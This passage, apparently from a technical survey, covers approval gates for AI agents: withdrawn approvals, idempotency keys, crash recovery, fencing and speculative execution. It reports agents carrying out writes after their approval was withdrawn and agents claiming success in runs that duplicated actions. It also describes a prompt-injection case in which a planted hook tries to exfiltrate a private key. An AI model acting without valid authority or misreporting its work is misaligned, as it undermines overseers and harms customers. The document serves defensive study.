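Payments are harder to protect because an ordinary payment provider doesn't check a shop's reservations. The sinks in these experiments were ticket services, databases and code repositories that Santos-Grueiro could modify. For a payment, the shop's own sender, which holds the provider's key, can consume the reservation and then contact the provider in a separate step. This leaves a gap of some milliseconds between the two steps, unless the provider supports a suitable condition on the payment itself.

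### Failures in released products

Santos-Grueiro checked whether approvals fail this way outside experiments by collecting security advisories for three widely used coding and personal agents. Under rules set before the reading began, each advisory had to describe a repaired flaw in which a lasting effect fell outside an approval. Seventeen advisories qualified, and four more were too ambiguous to count.

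In 12 of the 17 cases, nothing had changed between approval and action, but the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running the approved command with different arguments or on another machine. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as an edit to an approved script or a stricter policy. Thirteen of the 17 cases concern a single product, so the count is weak evidence about agents in general. Still, the cases suggest that shortening the gap between approval and action would solve only part of the problem, since an action that doesn't match the approval will pass even an instant check if the check doesn't compare the two.

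LangChain's approval component shows the reviewer the state of affairs when the model requests an action, accepts the decision later, and runs the action without checking that state again. Santos-Grueiro had five models work on ticket tasks and changed the ticket or the approval during the wait. In 23 runs that reached this point, LangChain 1.4.4 carried out 28 writes, all without valid authority. In the matching runs, an adapter that checked the evidence first refused all 28. A more careful model couldn't have prevented this, because the model had no turn between the change and the write.

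### Does telling the agent help?

In many tasks the agent does get another turn, and an agent that knows an approval was withdrawn might stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on simulated services. The prompt told the model to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool it could use to ask. Only the model's own restraint could prevent the write.

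| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The numbers count runs in which the model completed the task without valid authority. Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests.

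The first column is partly an artefact of the design, because an agent without a signal could not discover that somebody had withdrawn its approval. An agent could see the other changes by rereading the data, but the models still went ahead more often than not, GPT in 8 of 14 such cases and Gemma in 13. The notice worked very well for the three stronger models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it sent the write in the same turn as the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT called it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

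This is a reason for the shop to notify the agent of every withdrawn approval, since doing so takes little effort and prevents most mistakes by good models. Notification can't replace a check at the sink, because a withdrawal can always come after the last message the agent reads.

In a more realistic test, the coding agent OpenHands had to fix two historical bugs in a Python library, test the code and publish it. After the agent had read the release owner's approval for the production site, the owner withdrew that approval without notice. When the publishing service checked only that the repository had not changed, OpenHands published to production in all 12 runs with GPT, Fable and Sonnet. When the service also checked the approval in the same step as the publication, none of the 12 attempts succeeded. In 11 of those runs the agent then published to a staging site, which had a separate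 approval named in the instructions, and in the twelfth it stopped. The agent could therefore still do useful work after a last-moment refusal when it had an authorised alternative. With Qwen and Gemma, the agent rarely got as far as publishing, even without a withdrawal, so those runs add little evidence here.

Ordinary measures of success miss unauthorised changes. All the code that the three stronger models published passed its tests, including the 12 unauthorised releases. Santos-Grueiro also revoked permission just before the first change in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The benchmark's official scorer still gave full credit for every unauthorised change that completed the task, because it checks only the final database.

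### What exactly did the person approve?

An approval has to specify its action precisely enough that it can't be applied to a different action. SoundGate's key for the refund, `refund:4821`, doesn't include the amount. If the agent resubmits the held refund with the amount changed from $120 to $1,200, the gate treats it as the same effect. Khan lists computing the key from all the arguments as one option. Changing the amount would then produce a new effect, which needs its own approval.

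SoundGate uses a cryptographic tag to check that a decision is genuine, and this tag has the same weakness. It covers only the run, the key and the verdict, so it covers the amount only if the key does. In Khan's test, the gate refused both a forged approval and a forged rejection. But the tag doesn't verify the judgment behind a decision, so an attacker who controls a staff member's screen can trick them into giving a valid approval for the wrong refund.

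Frameworks differ in how they match a reviewer's decision to an action. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. The OpenAI Agents SDK looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. Bindschaedler and colleagues bind the approval to a digest of the exact content. If the reviewer edits the content, the record holds digests of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may be sent.

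Binding can also be too strict. Santos-Grueiro's LangChain policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket. When a model proposed two writes under approvals for version 7, the first write moved the ticket to version 8 and invalidated the approval for the second. A change to a field that nobody had read also led to refusals. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes checking the relevant facts instead of the version number. For a refund, a record of a replacement is relevant, but a courier's note on the order is not, even though it changes the version. In Santos-Grueiro's comparison, checks limited to the relevant facts allowed all nine harmless cases that service-wide counters had blocked, and still refused all the invalid ones. However, somebody has to decide in advance which facts are relevant, and the check will miss changes to any they forget.

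### Did the person understand the request?

A valid, genuine and exactly matched approval can still come from someone who didn't know what they were agreeing to. Some of the 12 mismatches in the advisories arose because the approval screen left out part of the command. Even when the screen is accurate, an approver can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the shop forbids giving a customer both a refund and a replacement, but one member of staff approves the refund and another approves the replacement. Each request looks fine on its own.

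*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal such a combination, and that a full log reveals it only to reviewers willing to piece it together. It proposes a display that starts with the consequence of the pending action, worked out from tracked records of what the agent has already done, and restates the user's original request. The refund screen would show that the customer is about to have both. When the system behind the display also served as a gate, it sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects.

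Bindschaedler and colleagues store the evidence shown to the reviewer, together with the version of the software that displayed it, so an investigator can later reconstruct the screen. The record can't show whether the reviewer read the evidence or what a colleague said to them.

### Denied effects and unfinished approvals

B1 to B4 don't require an approved action to happen. In their November 2026 study, Deng and colleagues audited two obligations: a rejected action must not happen, and an approved action must happen within a set number of turns if it is still possible and its conditions hold.

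In the first test, three models each received 100 situations from a simulated online retailer twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. There was no gate, so the outcome depended on the model.

| Model | Approved work completed | Rejected action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

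No model carried out any of the 300 rejected actions, but seven of the 300 approved actions remained unfinished. In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, 68 remained unfinished. Typically, the model completed one of two approved changes and then asked again about the other. At least one of these cases was not a mistake, because the model had found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it, as a careful employee would. The zero in the last column is encouraging, but by the study's interval, each model's true rate of carrying out rejected actions could be as high as 3.7%.

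Frameworks dropped far more approved effects than models did. Besides the tool feedback that Khan tested, CrewAI 1.15.37 can collect a person's decision on a workflow step. When such a workflow paused in one of several parallel branches, CrewAI saved the approval but sometimes kept no record that the approved step still had to run. It omitted 336 of 672 approved effects, but none of the 672 rejected effects happened. A repaired copy carried out all 672 approved effects. Google's Agent Development Kit had a related fault. When a user approved two parallel cancellations in one combined reply, only one of them happened, in all three tasks and with every model. These failures are safe in the sense of B1 to B4, but they make the gate unreliable, because a customer's approved refund may never arrive.

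The most serious result came from n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. Deng and colleagues ran publicly shared workflows with both an approval and a rejection, and could compare the outcomes in 59. In four of these, the protected action happened even after a rejection. Three didn't check the answer before sending a customer a message, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth correctly followed its rejection branch but then wrote the status "Approved". The researchers had picked workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so four in 59 isn't an estimate of the failure rate across n8n.

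All four workflows had an approval step in the right place, so they would have passed an inspection that only looked for one. Each also waited for an answer before acting. The shop can find this fault by running the same test refund twice, approving it once and rejecting it once, and comparing what reaches the payment provider.

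## What happens to the order after retries, cancellations and crashes?

A gate that handles both answers correctly can still let one approval lead to two refunds. If a failure makes the agent's software send a second request, the customer receives $240 in two payments, both made after the approval. A failure can also prevent the customer from receiving a refund that staff approved.

### How one approval becomes two effects

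After a pause or a crash, a framework restarts the agent from the last state it saved, and anything the agent did after that point may happen again. According to LlamaIndex's documentation page *durable workflows*, a step in progress when the program saved the state runs again from the top, so developers have to make its side effects safe to repeat. In Khan's probes, LangGraph repeated an effect after an ordinary approval.

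Users often report such problems. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected complaints about tool side effects from the communities around 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants, including repeated charges in n8n and e-mails that CrewAI sent again. None of the 12 ensured that each effect of a tool call happened exactly once.

SoundGate recognises the second attempt by its idempotency key, a stable name for one logical effect. A payment provider can make a similar check. According to Li (2026) in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Stripe returns the original charge if a key is repeated with the same parameters and rejects the request if the parameters differ.

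The shop needs both checks because a wrapper can still send the provider two requests after one release. The provider catches the second if both requests carry the same key.

### Where the key comes from

Khan describes three ways to choose the key.

| Source of the key | Why a re-run gets the same key | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name given by the caller, such as `refund:4821` | The same line of code builds the same name | A second, legitimate refund on that order looks like a repeat |
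| Hash of the arguments | The same arguments give the same hash | A reworded request gets a new key, and two intended payments with identical arguments get the same one |
| Identifier from the framework | The framework reuses the identifier | Some frameworks may issue a new identifier on each re-run |

Khan acknowledges that using a new key for each attempt removes the protection against repeats, yet writes that key mistakes lead to "omission and refusal, not duplication". That is true only of effects with the same identity, and a new key gives an attempt a new identity. The gate would hold a second $120 refund for approval, and staff might notice the repeat. It would send a second copy of the e-mail at once, because it needs no approval. A key that is too broad does less harm. If the shop refunds $20 for late delivery and then $100 for damage, both as `refund:4821`, the gate refuses the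 second refund and the error is visible.

Hashing works when a framework re-runs code with saved arguments, but it can fail when the model writes the call again. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference, sends the money and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the framework restores the state from before the transfer. The model writes a new reference, so the bank treats the request as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

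With a simulated bank, all ten restored runs duplicated the transfer, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The model made up a new reference after each restore, so the bank's duplicate check, which relied on that reference, missed the repeated transfer. Ten trials with one model are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

The safest remedy is for the wrapper to build the key from facts that don't change between attempts, such as the order number. For actions without such a fact, Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call and having a second model compare new calls with the log after a restore. If the intent is the same, the system returns the recorded reply without acting again. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch. They have not tested an implementation and acknowledge that the second model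 could misjudge a call.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds a time period to the hash, along with the agent, the type of action and its content. The shop can then deliberately make an identical payment in a later period. But a retry also gets a new key if a new period has begun since the first attempt. With ten-minute periods and a retry after one minute, this would happen about one time in ten.

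SoundGate identifies an effect by both its run and its key, so a customer who starts two runs by complaining twice can cause two separate `refund:4821` requests. The shop can guard against a double refund by leaving the run out of the key it sends to the provider.

Restoring an old state can bring back a used approval too. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who obtains a manager's single-use token for deleting Alice's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and has it delete Bob's data with the same token. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature. A server that kept its own list of used tokens refused every reuse. The record of used approvals therefore has to be stored where rewinding the agent doesn't change it.

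### A fence for cancelled runs

Keys identify repeated effects, but a cancelled run may also attempt new ones. SoundGate's fence refuses these too, so the gate doesn't have to find or stop the thread that is still running. The fence also lets the gate delete a finished run's records, because the gate can refuse a late retry without a record of whether it already released that effect.

Khan compares this to fencing tokens in distributed systems. Suppose a lock service gives worker A the right to change a file, loses contact with A, and then gives the right to worker B. If A was only slow, it may still try to write. So the service numbers each grant, giving A token 7 and B token 8. Once the storage system has received token 8, it rejects any write with token 7.

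The storage itself checks a fencing token, so there is no gap between the check and the write like the one between SoundGate's release and the payment. The token also lets B continue A's work, whereas SoundGate's fence ends the run for every worker. If two workers accidentally execute the same active run, SoundGate must rely on idempotency keys to keep them from duplicating each other's effects.

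Frameworks need similar protection for their saved state. In the LangChain forum post *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, a user asks for a test of whether a checkpointer, the component that saves an agent's state, refuses writes from a worker that has since been replaced. The refusal also has to be visible, but when the user signalled it with an exception in 56 configurations, the exception disappeared without a record in 28 of them.

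### Three moments at which the refund can fail

Suppose the wrapper's process crashes during the $120 refund. The gate keeps running, and the framework later restarts the step with the same key.

| Moment of the crash | Gate's record | Customer paid? | Result of the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | On hold | No | The refund stays on hold until staff decide |
| After the release, before the payment | Released | No | The gate refuses a duplicate, and the refund stays unpaid |
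| After the payment, before the reply | Released | Yes | The gate refuses a duplicate, which is correct |

The first crash is harmless if the new attempt arrives before staff decide. If staff approve while no wrapper is waiting, the gate records a release but nothing receives it, which leaves the refund in the same position as in the second row.

The gate's record is the same in the second and third rows, so the gate can't treat the two cases differently. Allowing the second attempt would pay the missing refund in one case and give the customer $240 in the other. SoundGate always refuses the second attempt, which satisfies clause B3 because "at most once" allows zero times. But if the refund never went out, the member of staff who approved it has no reason to suspect that.

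The wording of the refusal can also mislead the agent. Khan's wrapper reports a refused duplicate as an ordinary result meaning that the effect was not performed. This is true of the second attempt, but in the third row the agent could conclude that the refund failed and tell that to a customer who already has the money.

### What silence can reveal

Checking the provider's records before retrying fixes the problem if the records are up to date and the first request is no longer in transit, but Li proved that this cannot work in general.

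Suppose a refund request without a key times out at time *t*₀. Either the network lost the request, or the request is delayed and the provider will execute it at *t*₀ + δ. A completed refund takes time λ to appear in the provider's records. Now take any retry rule that always gets a lost refund paid within time *T*:

1. If the first request is lost, the rule can succeed only by sending another one, at some time no later than *t*₀ + *T*.
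2. If the first request is delayed by more than *T* + λ, the provider's records look the same up to that moment as they would if the request were lost.
3. The rule therefore sends another request in this case too.
4. The provider later executes the delayed request as well, and the customer receives $240.

The proof applies to gates as well as models because it depends only on what anyone can observe before the retry. There are two ways to avoid its conclusion. First, if the provider guarantees that no request executes more than Δ after a timeout, the shop can wait for Δ + λ and then check. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

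The other way is an idempotency key that the provider checks. The shop repeats the identical request with the same key until it gets an answer, which ensures that at least one request has an effect. Because the delayed original carries the same key, no more than one request has an effect.

Li tested nine recent models on simulated services, including billing and e-mail, and injected faults. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying, so they duplicated an action in just 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes the remaining risk without keys as a "small window", but Li's results suggest it is small only if requests don't stay in transit for long.

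Making keys available for every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs, since the agents used keys in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried. Software that attaches the keys can prevent both mistakes. Without keys, automatic retries in the client software cut the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%. The agent's own report is little help in finding duplicates, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained one.

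This suggests a way for the shop to complete the unpaid refund. A component outside the agent can store each released refund and keep sending it with the same provider key until the provider responds. The gate doesn't need to issue another release, because each retry is for the same refund.

### One effect or certified no effect

Tong and colleagues build this kind of recovery into AID-Guard. For a provider that accepts idempotency keys, the $120 refund would go through these steps:

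1. The system reserves one use of the approval and issues a single-use permission for the exact request.
2. Before contacting the provider, it stores the request on disk and marks the permission as used.
3. It sends the request with a key tied to its content.
4. If an answer arrives, it records the result and closes the case.
5. If no answer arrives, the approval stays reserved. The system can look up the result or repeat the identical request, but it cannot create a new one.

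Repeating the request doesn't solve every case. The shop may now want to abandon or replace the approved payment. The provider may also have deleted the key. For example, the e-mail service Resend keeps keys for 24 hours, so a retry after that could send a second message.

To abandon or replace the request safely, the shop has to know that the first one can never take effect. Tong and colleagues call this "certified no effect". An empty search result is insufficient, because the request may still be in transit, and cancelling the retry on the shop's own machine doesn't stop it. The provider has to end the first request in such a way that it will reject any late copy. AID-Guard records this as a delivery fence. It then either frees the reservation or transfers it to exactly one successor. If *E*(*r*) is the set of effects charged to reservation *r*, including any effect of the successor, the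 guarantee is

|*E*(*r*)| ≤ 1.

This recovery works only if the provider offers four things:

- a stable identity for the first request;
- an operation that permanently ends the request, and that either takes effect before the payment or fails because the payment has already happened;
- a reliable query that distinguishes a completed payment from an ended request;
- storage of that final status for as long as recovery may take.

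If any of these is missing, AID-Guard leaves the outcome marked as uncertain and does not issue a replacement. Someone then has to find out what happened, perhaps by asking the provider. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, require something similar of services that provide agents with accounts or computers. If the provider can't report the final state of an operation, the result stays in quarantine. Both designs are consistent with Li's proof, because they rely on a promise from the provider and leave the outcome open without one.

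Tong and colleagues tested the provider's part of the recovery in Stripe's test mode. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled an unpaid payment, rejected a late attempt to confirm it and completed one replacement payment. In another 30, the researchers sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment. The cancellation succeeded every time, so these trials did not test what happens when the payment goes through instead.

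In ten further trials, the software crashed after Stripe cancelled the payment but before recording the cancellation. After restarting, it refused to send a replacement until it had looked up the cancellation. None of these 70 trials produced a duplicate, nor did ten trials with Resend. Separate runs with a simulated provider tested the transfer of the approval to a successor.

In another test, removing AID-Guard's own recovery fence caused no additional effects, because the simulated provider's protections still caught the late request. Tong and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't make the fence unnecessary, but it does mean the test can't show how much the fence contributes.

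### When the gate itself crashes

SoundGate normally keeps its records in memory. If it crashed and restarted with an empty memory, it would treat a repeated e-mail as new and release it again. It would also accept submissions from runs that staff had cancelled.

Khan therefore provides an optional write-ahead log, a file in which the gate records each decision that changes its state. The gate answers the wrapper only after the operating system has confirmed that the record is on disk. If the gate answered first, it could crash before writing the record, and the wrapper could make a payment that the restarted gate had no record of.

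After a restart, the gate reads the whole log before it accepts any requests. It skips an incomplete last record, which a crash during a write can leave. If it finds damage earlier in the file, it does not start, because the damage may have erased a release or a cancellation.

The log doesn't record holds, so if the gate crashes while the $120 refund is waiting for approval, it loses the request, and a later approval releases nothing. The wrapper has to resubmit the refund, and staff have to decide on it again. No money moves without approval, but a shop whose approvals take hours needs a way to find and resubmit lost requests.

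Waiting for the disk after every decision is slow, so the gate can collect up to 512 records and write them together. Khan's group-commit lemma states that even with this batching, a crash never erases a decision that the gate has acknowledged. The argument depends on when the crash occurs:

- **Before the disk confirms the batch:** the gate has not acknowledged any record in it, so no wrapper has acted on one.
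- **After the confirmation but before the replies:** the records survive and only the replies are lost. A wrapper that tries again meets a refusal or a new hold.
- **After the replies:** every acknowledged record is already on disk.

In the middle case, an approved refund can again go unpaid, because the release is on disk but no wrapper received it. The lemma guarantees that the gate won't lose a release, but it doesn't guarantee that a wrapper will act on it.

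Khan's claim that a crash can damage only the last record seems too strong. The proof relies on that record being the only one the disk has not confirmed, but with batching, up to 512 records can be unconfirmed, and a disk doesn't necessarily store them in order. Damage to an earlier record in the batch could keep the gate from restarting. It couldn't cause a second payment, though, because the gate had not yet acknowledged any of those records.

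Khan also killed the gate in the middle of a run. While it was down, the wrapper blocked new effects. After the restart, the gate rejected submissions from cancelled runs and repeats of earlier releases, but accepted new work.

A company can run several copies of the gate so that it keeps working when one machine fails. Khan built a version with three copies that use Raft, a protocol that requires a majority to agree on each operation before the gate answers. When Khan killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds. The new leader blocked a second release of an effect that the old leader had already released, and it admitted new effects. This was a single test with all three copies on one machine, and the formal proofs cover the gate's logic but not the replication software.

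### A race between two records in LangGraph

A framework's own saved state can also depend on the order of two writes. LangGraph lets developers choose when it saves a run. LangChain describes the `"sync"` setting as the most durable because LangGraph then writes every checkpoint (a saved copy of the whole graph's state) before starting the next step.

Khan found that this setting still doesn't control the order in which LangGraph saves a finished node's result and the checkpoint that will supersede it. LangGraph gives both writes to a shared pool of threads without requiring the result to reach storage first. If the program crashes while saving the checkpoint, LangGraph reuses the result if it is already stored. Otherwise, it runs the node again, and a refund inside that node goes out twice.

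After a crash injected at the same point, the node ran again on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate effect on machines with different operating systems and numbers of processor cores. A developer whose machine always happens to save the result first could run the test many times without seeing a problem, even though nothing enforces that order.

Khan reports three proposed changes to LangGraph that would force it to save the result before the checkpoint. They would eliminate this race, but a crash could still happen after the payment and before LangGraph saves any result. An idempotency key protects against both problems, because the second attempt carries the same key whatever caused it.

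### Actions with several commit points

Some actions take effect in stages. An agent may authorise a card payment and capture it later, upload a file in parts and then complete the upload, or create a cloud server and then activate it. Each stage needs its own key. If the shop used `payment:4821` for both stages of a card payment, the gate would reject the capture as a duplicate of the authorisation.

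Each stage can also fail at any of the three moments in the refund example. A crash may leave a payment authorised but not captured, and SoundGate has no rule that connects the two stages. Khan advises requiring human approval for the stage that can't be reversed, which for a card payment is usually the capture.

If a later stage fails, the shop may want to reverse the earlier ones. The standard database method for this is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step has a compensating action, and when a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps already completed. *Atomix* (2026), by Mohammadi and colleagues, uses compensation in a transaction system for agents. According to Khan, the system delays the effects it can hold back, tracks when each resource is ready to commit, and, if the transaction fails, compensates for effects that have already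 gone out.

Compensation can replace prevention when the reversal restores everything that matters and nobody has relied on the effect in the meantime. Releasing a card authorisation before capture comes close to meeting these conditions, although the customer can't spend the reserved money until the release. A mistaken refund is harder to reverse, because the shop has to get the money back from the customer. The shop can't reverse an e-mail that promises a refund, and can only apologise for it.

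Reversing the payment may also leave other effects in place. Zhu and Wang point out that an agent can buy a service, receive a credential for it and get a refund while the credential still works. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was charged twice.

A compensating action is an effect too, so it needs its own idempotency key and can get lost in a crash. With SoundGate, it may also need its own run. If staff cancel a run after the authorisation but before the capture, the fence rejects every later submission from that run, including the request to release the customer's money. The shop has to submit that request under a separate run.

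## What does waiting for approval cost?

Saving each decision to disk and copying it to other machines protects the gate's records but delays every effect further. This added delay is tiny compared with the delay from human review. If a replicated gate added 21.5 milliseconds to each of 100,000 refunds a year, the delays would total about 36 minutes. A reviewer who spent one minute on each refund would need nearly 1,700 hours, which is most of a full-time job. Each customer may wait much longer than that minute, because the reviewer has to get to the request first.

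### The gate's own delay

Khan measured SoundGate on a workstation, where deciding to release an effect took about 290 nanoseconds. Almost all the remaining delay came from sending messages and storing records.

| Setup | Median time per answer |
|---|---|
| One gate with its records in memory, on the same machine as the wrapper | 53 microseconds |
| One gate that saves each decision to disk before answering | 7 to 11 milliseconds |
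| Three copies of the gate on one machine | 0.42 milliseconds |
| Three copies with an emulated network round trip of 10 milliseconds | 21.5 milliseconds |

The three copies keep their records in memory, so on one machine they respond faster than a single gate that waits for its disk. Over a long-distance network, a response takes about two round trips, one between the wrapper and the leading copy and one between the leading copy and the others. The emulation slowed both round trips, so it overstates the delay for a wrapper that runs close to the leading copy.

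A gate that saves to disk would make a 200-millisecond payment request roughly 5% slower. That delay is small compared with the model call before the payment, which typically takes seconds, and a human decision, which takes seconds to minutes. The gate also has enough capacity for the shop. A shop with 100,000 refunds a year sends one about every five minutes, and this gate answered 124 requests a second with one client. With 128 clients it answered nearly 12,000 a second, because it saves many decisions together.

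Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate with a simpler program that checked the same evidence. CommitGate's check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer because it uses a general-purpose evidence format. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds with CommitGate, on average less than 1 millisecond longer than with the simpler program.

When many workers want to change the same record, refusals are a bigger problem than latency. In bursts of 16 simultaneous requests for one record, at most one write succeeded. A successful write advanced the record's version, which invalidated the other 15 requests however long their reservations lasted.

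### Does the gate get in the way of legitimate work?

Khan ran GPT-4o through the same 20 τ-bench retail episodes with and without SoundGate. A program approved every submission immediately. The gate released all 20 writes the agent submitted, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The median episode lasted 37.3 seconds with the gate and 37.9 without it.

The gate refused none of the twenty writes, but at 95% confidence its true refusal rate could still be as high as 14%. The gate's code is better evidence, because it contains no rule that would refuse a new, approved effect in an active run.

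The sample is even less informative about task success. The results differed in 8 of the 20 episodes, with the ungated agent doing better in five and the gated agent in three. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the model and the simulated customer, which is plausible because the gate delayed each write by about a millisecond and changed nothing else. But by a rough calculation, the counts alone are consistent with the gate lowering the success rate by as much as 37 percentage points or raising it by as much as 17. The test also didn't include waiting for a person, which is the main drawback of approval.

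### What keeps running during a hold

SoundGate holds only the refund, but the agent's framework determines how much other work can continue in the meantime. In LangGraph, a refund tool that waits for its verdict keeps the current superstep open. Parallel branches in that superstep can finish, but later supersteps can't start until it ends.

Khan notes that the work that continues may rely on outdated information. Suppose another branch reads the shop's remaining refund budget while the $120 refund is on hold. The agent may then plan to spend money needed for the pending refund. Any further refund still needs its own approval, but SoundGate doesn't warn anyone that the plan relied on an old figure.

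Serialising the effects would avoid some of these problems at a much higher price. A framework that let no effect in a step happen until staff had answered every approval request would also delay an unrelated e-mail. If it asked for approvals one at a time, the delays would add up. For independent actions that take times *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, the total is

max(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) in parallel, but *t*₁ + … + *t*ₙ in sequence.

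Three reviewers who each need ten minutes per refund could finish three refunds in ten minutes if they worked at the same time, but would need half an hour if they worked one after another. SoundGate also processes submissions one at a time, but this hardly matters when each decision takes less than a microsecond.

### When nobody decides

An effect on hold can wait forever, a problem known as starvation. Khan proposes a watchdog, a separate program that sends the gate an ordinary rejection once a deadline has passed. In a test with a half-second deadline, the gate refused the neglected effect and kept refusing it when the wrapper resubmitted it and when a genuine approval arrived late. Another effect was approved in time and went ahead, and the watchdog's later rejection changed nothing. If the watchdog crashes, the effect stays on hold, so no money moves.

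Rejecting refunds automatically at a deadline adds work and delay because a rejection is final. An employee who comes back from lunch to find `refund:4821` rejected can't approve it. The agent has to submit the refund under a new key, and someone has to review the new request. If review times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 20 minutes, a one-hour deadline would reject about 5% of refunds before anyone had decided, and a half-hour deadline about 22%. Approving automatically at the deadline would spare those customers the delay, but it would pay refunds that nobody had approved, as the wrapper that pays after 30 seconds does.

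### Letting the agent work ahead

*Kairos* lets the agent keep working while an action awaits approval, as if the action had gone ahead. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and a monitor outside it intercepts file changes and network requests. A written policy blocks any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to its destination. The policy defers everything else to an oracle, which can be a person or a language model.

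What the agent can do in the meantime depends on the effect.

| Effect | While the decision is pending |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | The monitor applies the change to a copy that only the agent sees |
| A request that changes something and only reports success | The monitor holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| A request for information the agent needs | The agent waits |

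A request for a web page can't be deferred because no stand-in could supply the page's contents.

Working ahead can also improve the decision. In the paper's main example, a coding agent follows a web guide's instructions to install a hook, a small program that runs before each code commit. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. The monitor puts the hook in the copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its code, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to an attacker. The policy refuses that request, and the attempt gives the oracle good reason to discard the hook. A gate that had to decide immediately would not have had this evidence.

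After the first deferral, the monitor holds the agent's effects in a speculative scope and resolves them as a unit. It applies the staged changes and sends the held request if the oracle approves, and discards both if the oracle refuses. The prototype can keep only one scope open and must resolve it before the agent sends another request that changes something. An e-mail announcing the refund therefore can't go out before the decision on the refund. This also limits how much time the agent saves. If a reviewer takes ten minutes, the agent can work ahead only until its next such request.

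Discarding the changes doesn't erase them from the agent's context, the text that the model reads on each turn. After a refusal, the context may still contain a stand-in reply that reports a successful refund. The monitor adds a notice that lists the withheld effects and instructs the agent to continue with the rest of the task. The notice allows the agent to retry a withheld effect only if the task explicitly requires it. The model could fail to follow these instructions, but its next attempt would also have to pass the monitor.

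The evaluation used three benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Each cell gives the result without a defence, then with the monitor.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
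| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | Not reported |

A strict version that refused every effect the policy could not release stopped about as many attacks on AgentDojo, but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Deferring those effects to an oracle instead doubled the number of tasks completed. In ordinary AgentDojo runs, the policy released 83% of effects without the oracle. The oracle's model calls raised token use by 17.7% in these runs and 33.6% under attack.

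Holds reduced task success more on AgentDyn, where tasks are open-ended and later steps often depend on earlier ones. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate under attack, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%.

These results are good evidence that deferral beats immediate refusal, but they don't show how well the design works with human approvers. A language model acted as the oracle in every test, so the agent never had to work ahead for the minutes or hours that a person might take. The tools were also simulated, and each configuration ran only once.

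### Why old logs cannot predict a gated agent

Before installing a gate, the shop might count the actions in last year's logs that the gate would have stopped. Ray proves that such a count can't generally predict the gate's safety or cost, because a blocked agent may do things it never did while free to act.

The proof compares two agents, A and B, that each propose two actions. The gate relies on a judge that gives every action the same score, whether the action is good or bad.

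1. Each agent's first action violates the policy with probability *q*. If the gate allows it, the second action is harmless. The two agents therefore produce the same logs when nobody gates them.
2. If the gate blocks the first action, A still proposes a harmless second action, but B proposes one that violates the policy with probability *p*.
3. To rule out every violation, the gate has to block the first action of both agents. It can then allow A's second action but has to block B's.
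4. The expected number of harmless actions that the gate blocks is 1 − *q* for A and (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) for B.

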